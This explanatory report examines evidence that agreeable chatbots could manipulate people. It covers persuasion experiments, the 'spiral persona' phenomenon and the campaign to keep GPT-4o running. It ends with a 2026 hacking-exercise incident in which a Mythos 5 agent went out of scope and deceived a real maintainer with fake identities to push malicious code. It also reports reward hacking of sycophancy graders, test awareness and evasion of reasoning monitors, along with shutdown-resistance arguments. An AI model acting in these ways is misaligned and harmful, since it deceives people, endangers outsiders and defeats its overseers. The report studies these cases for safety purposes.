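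In the policy conversations, a second model found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8 percent when they did not, yet the two versions were about equally successful. People changed their minds less when replies appealed to fear and guilt, and more when replies blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, since individual tactics were not assigned at random, but they suggest that an AI with its own goals could achieve much of what it wanted through selective argument. Because its goal would be hidden, this would count as manipulation under a looser definition, even if almost nothing it wrote looked manipulative.

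Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the methods that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

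So AI models steered opinions, but when it came to action they mostly amplified existing inclinations. The study of expert persuaders complicates this a little. It ended with a contest to raise donations for Save the Children, in which people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the professional fundraisers raised it by 7. However, few people have anything against Save the Children, so this may also have been amplification. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the conversation no longer had a detectable effect.

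### Spiral personas

Outside the laboratory, some people have done much more for a chatbot than sign a petition. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who came to believe they had "awakened" a being inside ChatGPT, usually GPT-4o, and began to spread its writings. Lopez calls these chatbot characters "spiral personas" because so many of them wrote about spirals and recursion in a mystical style.

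According to Lopez, the pattern was almost absent before January 2025 and began spreading quickly at the start of April. A user with an ordinary Reddit account would introduce the persona to other Reddit users, and within weeks the persona was writing nearly all of the account's posts. Many users shared "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", files that record a persona so that someone can revive it elsewhere. Others campaigned for AI rights. Some carried messages between two personas, and in one exchange the personas switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance. Lopez decoded it and found statements in favour of preserving life and avoiding violence.

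These users were doing things that would help an AI that wanted to survive and multiply. Lopez takes seriously the possibility that some personas intended this, but does not think it is the most likely explanation. Lopez points out that biological parasites usually have no intentions, and that most of these personas were probably not malicious, even where the relationship harmed the user.

The best evidence of steering is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same few themes. If the chatbots had only amplified what each user brought, the results should have been as varied as the users. Something in the model seems to have steered conversations toward those themes. It need not have been a goal, because a model can have a habitual style that it drifts into whenever a conversation turns mystical. The seeds are another possible explanation, since people who started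 from the same prompts would get similar personas. Lopez also found personas that rejected the spiral talk, and these seemed to be mirroring their users.

Lopez read hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, without using AI to find or record them, and saw only a few full transcripts. Public posts show what a user and a persona produced together, but they rarely show which of them suggested it. Because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, the survey can't show how often conversations with GPT-4o followed it.

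In *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, Douglas (2026) argues that what reproduces is a pattern of ideas that can live in both models and people, and that the persona is a symptom of it. The most successful patterns are the ones that get people to pass them on, whatever any persona intends. A persona's spread therefore doesn't prove that it had a plan. Nor does a kind manner prove that it is safe, because a persona could sincerely want peaceful friendship and still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms its hosts.

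If this idea is right, a pattern that depends on a long private relationship should do its host limited harm, like a parasite that needs its host alive, while one that spreads through mass posting can do more harm and still spread. Douglas expected distinct strains to appear within about a year and wrote that finding the personas still uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Repeating Lopez's survey could now test this.

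One commenter on Lopez's post objected to the comparison with parasites. The commenter argued that users who believed the personas were sentient and in trouble were giving a kind of humanitarian aid when they posted on the personas' behalf. Calling this infection, in the commenter's view, was like describing Christianity as a text that makes its hosts put up large buildings, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that most users acted from decent motives such as altruism and curiosity, but replied that a host's motives don't determine whether something is a parasite. Lopez also thought that the personas had encouraged users' sense of their own importance, and that this motivated users as much as sympathy did.

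The objection explains why people acted without assuming that they had lost their will, but it doesn't explain why they believed the chatbots were sentient. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs often encouraged that belief. Someone who helps a chatbot because it told them that it suffers is acting from sympathy but has also been led, whether or not the chatbot meant to lead them. The posts can't show whether it did.

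### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after users protested. It retired the model on 13 February 2026. By protesting in 2025, thousands of people kept an AI model running, which is one of the goals safety researchers expect a misaligned AI to have.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote in an online post that GPT-4o had resisted shutdown in real life, since its "brainwashed minions" had succeeded in getting it back. A critic replied that this blurred two hypotheses. The first was that GPT-4o had strategically pursued its own survival across many separate conversations. The second was that OpenAI had trained a sycophantic model that people liked, and they complained when it disappeared. The critic thought the second was true and that most others did too.

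Demski accepted the distinction and supposed that the second story was mostly right, but answered that the capability had been demonstrated either way. A future AI plotting to avoid shutdown could use the same power over people. A very capable AI that did little planning of its own and only imitated the story of GPT-4o could also use it, as could a person who deliberately trained such a model as a weapon.

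Other participants looked for a middle position. One suggested that models might be selected for their ability to resist shutdown, whether or not they resist deliberately. Another pointed out that a sycophantic model supports whatever its user wants, so if the user wants to save the model, it will encourage the campaign and help write the posts. One participant saw GPT-4o's style throughout the protests and concluded that it had orchestrated them. When asked for examples, others gave a plainer account, in which upset people asked their usual chatbot for advice and received it.

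Another objection was that the protesters should not be treated as victims. Some may have got real value from GPT-4o, found its replacement colder, and resented that it was withdrawn because it had harmed a small minority of others.

Two studies of posts with the hashtag #keep4o support this last objection up to a point. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like it, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Many users were angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model, and Lai concludes that losing this choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights. On that account,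 OpenAI's decision triggered the protest, and GPT-4o did not need to incite anyone.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the longer period from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its replies, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts, so the exact shares are uncertain.

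Neither study can show what GPT-4o wrote to these people in private. Their good reasons for defending it don't rule out influence, because someone whom a chatbot had talked into defending it would also give reasons. Transcripts would distinguish the critic's two hypotheses. If GPT-4o had a strategy for survival, it should have raised the subject of its survival unprompted, even with users who had shown no interest in it. If it was only sycophantic, it should have helped just as eagerly when a user wanted to campaign for its removal, which OpenAI could test in an afternoon.

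Until someone does, the protests are about equally likely under either hypothesis. They do show that a chatbot can win strong loyalty from some of its users, and Demski is right that this matters regardless of intent. But a manipulator needs to do more than win loyalty. The protesters campaigned for something they already wanted, and nothing in the episode shows that GPT-4o could have used their loyalty for a purpose they disliked, although people will probably do more for a chatbot they regard as a friend.

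The argument from selection also still holds, with a qualification. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that it had brought the model back because some paying users wanted more time and preferred its warmth, and that their feedback had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The protest therefore influenced later models as well as keeping GPT-4o available for longer. If companies keep responding in this way, later models will inherit the traits that make users fight to keep a model, without any model having planned it. But OpenAI was also pushing in the other direction, since according to Wu it presented lower emotional reliance as one of the improvements in GPT-5.

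The protesters kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, but they did not prevent its final retirement, even though they posted more around it than at any earlier time. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though this figure understates demand because the company had restored the model only for paying customers.

### How far the route is open

The evidence for the route claim is good on steering and on serious harm separately, but missing for the two together. In the experiments, AI models steered people towards positions they had opposed, but the results were survey answers, signatures and small sums of money. The chat harms include ruined lives and deaths, but as far as anyone can tell the chatbots were following their users' lead. No study shows a chatbot steering people into serious harm that they had no inclination towards, and no ethics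 committee would allow an experiment that attempted it.

Brooks's case therefore doesn't show that a similar chatbot could have convinced him to empty his bank account for a stranger. The chatbot helped to convince him that he was a genius, which he had reasons to want to be true. The persuasion experiments don't show it either. A person who changes their mind about a high-speed railway after 14 minutes gives up very little by doing so, and most of the change fades within months.

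But a manipulator may not need to steer most people. It could look for those who already lean its way and amplify them. The petition experiments suggest that conversation is most effective at getting people to act when they already lean that way, and the campaign for GPT-4o suggests that a manipulator might need only a few such people. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. If one user in 10,000 were ready to act on an AI's behalf, a service with 500 million users would have 50,000 such people.

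To recruit them, an AI would have to recognise them and pursue the same aim in thousands of separate conversations. Williams and colleagues' models learned to recognise vulnerable people when their training supplied clear signs of who was vulnerable. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o could pursue one aim across conversations. The aim would also need to attract sympathisers, as keeping a beloved model online and AI rights both do. Helping an AI get round its own company's security would appeal to far fewer people, though a handful of employees might be enough.

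The claim that agreeing with people is a route to leading them is therefore well supported for opinions and small favours. It is also fairly well supported for serious harm where the chatbot builds on something the user already hopes or fears, because chatbots probably worsened some users' delusions. It is still a conjecture for serious acts that people would otherwise reject. The second case is enough to worry about, because a misaligned AI could choose which users to target based on their hopes and fears, while a sycophantic chatbot only responds to whoever uses it.

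## Which checks existed and what they caught

An AI trying to recruit users through conversation would first have to pass its developer's tests. After release, the company could catch it through monitoring, users or their families could notice something wrong, and reporters, courts and regulators could step in. GPT-4o was subject to all of these checks. They led to a fix for its heaviest flattery in less than a week, but users' delusions and dependence went on for weeks or months in many conversations.

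### Tests before release

In April 2025, OpenAI's safety tests mostly checked whether a model would help someone do harm. The tests that could block a launch covered malicious requests and, for the most capable models, cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. It had tests for deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and the way chatbots mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

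Most of these tests were designed around dangerous requests, but a delusional spiral can develop without one. Short tests could also miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. ChatGPT's first replies to Allan Brooks about pi, for example, would have looked harmless in any test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a newer test set for forbidden content as highly multi-turn, unlike the company's standard one.

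After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' impressions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company has since dropped a launch planned for October 2026 because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It misreported its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform.

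This is a real change from April 2025, when good user figures outweighed the testers' doubts. But this kind of deception is fairly easy to test for, because the company can compare the model's report with a log of its actions. The company can't use a log to tell whether a chatbot praised someone to make them dependent.

### Monitoring and the user's own judgment

Within two days of finishing the April release, OpenAI knew from internal signals and from users that it had a problem. It had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, so users noticed the flattery without being told that the model had changed.

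The flattery was easy to notice because everyone got it at once and people could compare screenshots. A delusional spiral is harder to notice because it is private, gradual and tailored to one person. Brooks was suspicious, but he mostly raised his doubts with ChatGPT itself. Ratings would not have exposed such cases either, since Claude users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average.

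OpenAI already had tools that could have flagged Brooks's conversation, as Steven Adler showed by running them on part of it. Running them on everyone would have been harder. If a tool wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would raise 350,000 false alarms a week among 700 million users, far too many for staff to read. The company could still have had the model respond differently in flagged conversations without staff reading them.

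The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions* describes a July 2026 lawsuit with a similar complaint about monitoring. Michael Lines says he repeatedly told GPT-4o that he took medication for bipolar disorder. He alleges that over several weeks it validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ, and that OpenAI never flagged his messages for human review. He attempted suicide and survived. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing.

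OpenAI now monitors more than it used to. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations. This should help when no single message reveals the risk. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, for example to browse the web or run code. This monitoring would not cover a model that influenced people only by talking.

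Users' judgment can also work against a fix. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model, many users demanded the old one back. *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong notes, describes two lessons a company could draw from the complaints. One is that sycophancy is terrifying and worth great effort to avoid. The other is that much of a model's popularity depends on it.

### Families and reporters

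Families can see a person change, but they usually don't see what the chatbot writes to that person. Brooks's brother noticed, but ChatGPT helped Brooks disregard him.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that sues technology companies, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. The group says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

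The word "unprompted" matters for the route claim because, if a court accepted it, this would be a case of a chatbot steering someone into serious harm, which the other evidence lacks. But the group also says that ChatGPT turned Habib's wish to better himself against him, so even by its account the chatbot built partly on a wish he already had. No court has tested either statement.

Reporters did more than anyone else to make the delusions public. They depended on people like Brooks, who had recovered and could share a transcript, or on bereaved families with access to the logs. Someone who still believed what a chatbot had told them would have had no reason to contact a reporter.

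### Courts and regulators

The courts have been the slowest check. A year after the Raine family sued OpenAI, the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, and the company had already retired GPT-4o. Plaintiffs had filed at least 13 suits over alleged harm from that model by October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

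The suits can still affect companies before any verdict by making harm expensive and chat logs public. The plaintiffs rely largely on product liability and negligence, which concern how OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT, so they can win without proving that the chatbot had any aim. A win would therefore be little evidence for or against the disposition claim.

State attorneys general moved somewhat faster. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They linked chatbots to at least six deaths and demanded more rigorous testing (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier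 Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each state filed separately in its own courts, though some accounts treat the suits as one case. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which is based on a Reuters story, the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and creating a public nuisance, and they want courts to order changes to ChatGPT.

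The attorneys general also ask the courts to forbid OpenAI from building self-improving AI without a guarantee that it will respect human values. This demand applies the open-route reading, because it uses harm from an agreeable chatbot to seek control over much more capable systems.

OpenAI's spokesman answered that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) noted in early December that the states had acted without waiting for federal AI rules. The allegations remain unproven.

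### How much the repairs achieved

OpenAI first responded to the flattery by changing the model's standing instructions, which are easy to modify but, as OpenAI acknowledges, have less effect than further training. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and included the scores in the reward signal. The table includes the results of that change and of later work on mental health.

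| Published | What OpenAI measured | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5 main model: 0.052 |
| August 2025 | Sycophancy in a sample of replies to real users | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main model: 69% lower for free users, 75% for paying users |
| October 2025 | Desired behaviour in more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations | August version of GPT-5: 27% | October version: 92% |
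| October 2025 | Undesired responses in difficult conversations, as judged by mental-health experts | GPT-4o | October version of GPT-5: 39% fewer |
| October 2026 | Replies that followed policy in long simulated conversations about self-harm | An earlier model: 86% | Newer models: about 99% |

In its launch announcement for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies in test conversations fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. The drop in conversations with real users was about as large. But a model that loses reward whenever a grader detects flattery can learn to flatter in ways the grader misses. Such reward hacking would improve the scores without helping users, and a measurement of live conversations would also miss it if it used a similar grader.

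The 27 percent figure comes from a news report, *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, and is for a version of GPT-5 released eight days after that launch. OpenAI had just cut sycophancy by nearly two thirds on its own test, yet the model mishandled most of these harder conversations. A good sycophancy score was evidently a poor predictor of how a model would treat a user in a mental-health crisis.

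The human experts found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. The automated score's rise from 27 to 92 percent means that failures fell by 89 percent, whereas the experts found only 39 percent fewer undesired responses, according to OpenAI's results as quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experts compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August GPT-5, and the conversations may have differed.

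OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced separate tests for unhealthy emotional dependence and for other mental-health problems, which the company said would become part of its standard testing before each release. It appeared six months after the flattering update and about five months after Brooks's conversation.

The 99 percent figure counts replies, and a long conversation contains many. At that rate, a conversation with 100 replies would contain one failure on average, compared with 14 at the earlier rate. If failures were independent, 63 percent of such conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But they probably aren't independent, because in the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, one delusional message from the chatbot made another more likely. Clustered failures affect fewer conversations, but the affected conversations could go badly wrong.

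More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation and improved in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. However, the safety, health and alignment chapters of the model's card have no section on sycophancy or persuasion, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the score of 0.052 has gone up or down since GPT-5.

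OpenAI has also published a test that others can run. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and left a gap in understanding other situations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test consists of 1,215 artificial conversations, just over half of them about problems that are not acute. For each conversation, two clinicians independently wrote criteria for a good answer and a third reviewed them. The criteria include whether the model checks the user's beliefs against reality, which ChatGPT failed to do for Brooks. Models still had trouble asking for context and judging urgency. The test is not an independent check, because OpenAI designed it, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol to mark the answers and published the results.

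Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published the broadest independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions that several companies released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but some still struggled when suicide came up in role-play or creative writing. According to Helen Toner, Brooks's conversation was closer to role-play than to an obvious crisis.

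Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic mostly addressed them by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service. Other companies that build products on the same model write their own instructions, so this fix may not reach their users. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi also found some slippage on measures of harmlessness in the later models, though not enough to be worrying, and suspected that the marking scheme often penalized the model for correct responses.

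### Manipulation in companies' safety frameworks

Large AI companies keep separate rules for the most severe dangers. They test each major model for certain abilities and promise stronger safeguards if a model passes a threshold. The first version of OpenAI's rules, the 2023 Preparedness Framework, included persuasion among the tracked risks. OpenAI removed persuasion in a revision of 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the flattering update, and said it would address the risk through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Persuasion has not returned to the list. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, gives the tracked categories as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

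Keeping persuasion on the list would probably have made no difference to the April update. OpenAI ran its tests for severe risks on models that might be more capable than any before, and the update was a routine change to GPT-4o. The tests also measured whether a model could shift political opinions, not whether it agreed with whatever the user already thought. Removing persuasion from the list matters more for deliberate manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an ordinary update had made GPT-4o noticeably more persuasive by March 2025, and OpenAI's current framework does not require the company to look for such a change.

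In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at the company are the kind of evidence needed to judge whether a model has reached that threshold. The definition concerns people who misuse a model, but a test of how well a model can manipulate would be informative whether the aim came from a person or from the model itself.

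The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. OpenAI signed the code three months after dropping persuasion from its own list of risks. Google and Anthropic also signed, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's definition of harmful manipulation centres on strategic attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, so it fits a propaganda campaign much better than one man's conversations with a chatbot in a Toronto suburb.

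### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the objective or the effect, so a regulator would not have to prove that anyone intended to harm the user. But a company could argue that behaviour its model learned in training was not purposeful.

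American states have passed narrower laws about companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in certain circumstances, to tell users that they are not talking to a person. California's law also lets people sue if they have been harmed.

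These rules respond to deaths like Adam Raine's. They would have helped Brooks less, who knew that Lawrence was a machine, and they don't forbid chatbots from flattering people or encouraging them to keep talking. It was also unclear how much the federal government would let states regulate AI. ConsumerAffairs reported in December 2025 that President Trump was planning an executive order to stop them.

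### How well the guard claim holds

The checks that existed in 2025 missed delusional conversations that went on for weeks, and OpenAI tolerated GPT-4o's agreeableness after learning about it. These failures are also evidence against relying on those checks to catch deliberate manipulation. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o was not trying to hide its behaviour, so checks that missed it would probably also miss a model that was.

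That argument is weaker for the checks of late 2026. The earlier checks failed largely because no one was looking. Now OpenAI tests for emotional dependence and delusions before each release, outside researchers run their own tests, and a company that ignores the results risks being sued. Protection against obvious flattery and obvious crises is clearly better than it was.

Most of these repairs, however, began with visible harm, which a covert manipulator would avoid causing. If an AI persuaded thousands of people, over several months, to oppose a rule that would have restricted it, they would regard the opinion as their own and have no reason to complain. Their families would see nothing alarming, courts would have no injury to compensate, and satisfaction scores might even rise.

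Pre-release tests do not depend on visible harm, but they are built to find patterns their designers already know, so published sycophancy tests could miss the selective manipulation that Williams and colleagues' chatbots had learned.

The other weakness is that models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a marked improvement on sycophancy, but also that the model's internal activity appears to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of such awareness on behaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which OpenAI reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A scheming model could use this awareness to behave well until a test was over, while a model that flatters without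 any aim would gain nothing from it.

The strongest reply is that an AI company can search millions of stored conversations for a pattern that no single user could see, whereas most of a human manipulator's conversations go unrecorded. Sharma and colleagues found distorted beliefs by searching Claude conversations, without relying on user complaints. The more people an AI pushed towards the same end, the more transcripts it would leave and the easier the pattern would be to find. But the company would have to search for that pattern, and Sharma and colleagues were looking for harm to individual users, not for a common purpose behind many harmless-looking conversations.

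The guard claim is still more likely true than false for covert manipulation, but the evidence is indirect. The chat harms show that companies can miss a serious problem for months and then improve their checks within a year. Nobody has reported applying a company's full current set of checks to a model trained to manipulate people covertly.

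## A case of deliberate deception and how it compares

The closest observed case of an AI deliberately manipulating a real person came from a hacking exercise rather than a chatbot. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. An agent is a model that can use tools to act over many steps without a person directing each one. One agent invented several people and used them to pressure a software developer to accept malicious code.

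### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, the institute counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet against people and organisations that had no part in the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

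That agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded, without properly checking, that the network got software from a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The project's maintainer had no connection to the test. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code to the project, and an outside developer examined the change and publicly warned about the code.

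The agent, which had researched the people who ran the project, kept going and used fake identities to assure the maintainer that the code was safe. It called the problem an honest mistake, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and tried to add malicious code again. It also considered starting over under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and the run ended when the agent used up its text allowance.

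The institute found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and Liu and Gold (2026), in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, quote the institute as saying it had never before seen such severe deception of a real person, "unprompted, in the real world".

### How much the test conditions explain

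To measure the most the models could do, the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The public cannot use the models in this form. In some runs, faulty instructions also put a part of the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part in seven of its ten runs with such instructions, XenoSpectrum reports. Near-impossible tasks may lead models to break rules, but some agents also went out of bounds when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

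Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports a similar view from Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said, and talk of AI going rogue can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, was more worried. He pointed out that several developers' models had behaved like this, even though the companies have huge financial incentives to prevent it.

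Mitchell's explanation accounts well for how the episode began. Deceiving people is an ordinary part of hacking, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the institute did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. But if missing instructions were the whole explanation, supplying them should have made the agent stop.

A more basic doubt was also whether Mythos 5 had deceived a real person at all. It called the people it was writing to "personas", as if the institute had invented them for the exercise. Simulated exercises often include invented people, and lying to one is no worse than bluffing in a game. The institute and Anthropic both investigated this and published separate reports on 23 October 2026.

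### What the replays showed

Both teams reran the incident from chosen points, changed the model's input, and checked whether its behavior changed. A single chat transcript cannot provide this kind of evidence. The institute ran its replays in a simulation with no internet access, so they put nobody at risk.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's method. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. These included that the maintainer was a real outsider, that the account was outside the authorised targets and that an attack would have real consequences. The researchers then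 either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition had a large effect, whereas the researchers detected no effect from information about harm. Still, a 12 percent failure rate makes the prohibition a weak safeguard.

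Anthropic's replays suggest that a warning is much more effective before an attack begins than during one. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the share of runs in which Mythos 5 went on to attack fell from 83 to 13 percent when the company edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

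This fits the institute's result. Its replays also started after the agent had begun to act against the maintainer, and if 5 percent of such runs stop, a set of 25 will contain no stops about 28 percent of the time (0.95²⁵). Infobae reports that Anthropic calls the effect "momentum", meaning that after several steps the model takes its own progress notes as evidence that its course is already approved.

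### Why the claim of a simulation did not hold up

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons to think the maintainer was not. They listed 15 kinds of reason that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90 percent of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI. But many human programmers use such assistants, so the file would be there either way. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which the model was supposed to show. Mythos 5 sometimes even cited the date being in 2026, although that date was correct.

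Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that this was a simulation, which allowed the attack to continue, whereas a model that merely reasons badly need not favour any conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The invalid reasons became more frequent as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs an AI judge found that the new evidence counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise, and in only one run that it supported a connection. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

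Anthropic had found something similar in September, when it assessed an earlier incident. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public website while describing the internet as simulated. The company showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run on its own. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems, but in its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly treated about 1 percent as real. The model could evidently recognise the evidence when shown each piece separately, but not during the task.

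None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew it was deceiving a real person. A model trained on many simulated exercises has some reason to expect another, and in the replays of the incident it would have been right to suspect one. But Mythos 5 considered whether its tools' results were simulated in only 9 percent of those replays, and it attacked regardless of what it said about the maintainer when asked. An honest mistake about whether the maintainer was real therefore explains little of its persistence. Whether or not it believed the maintainer was real, it was trying to get someone to approve code by making them believe false things.

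### Why newer models did better

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack an outsider to complete its task. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
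|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
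| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

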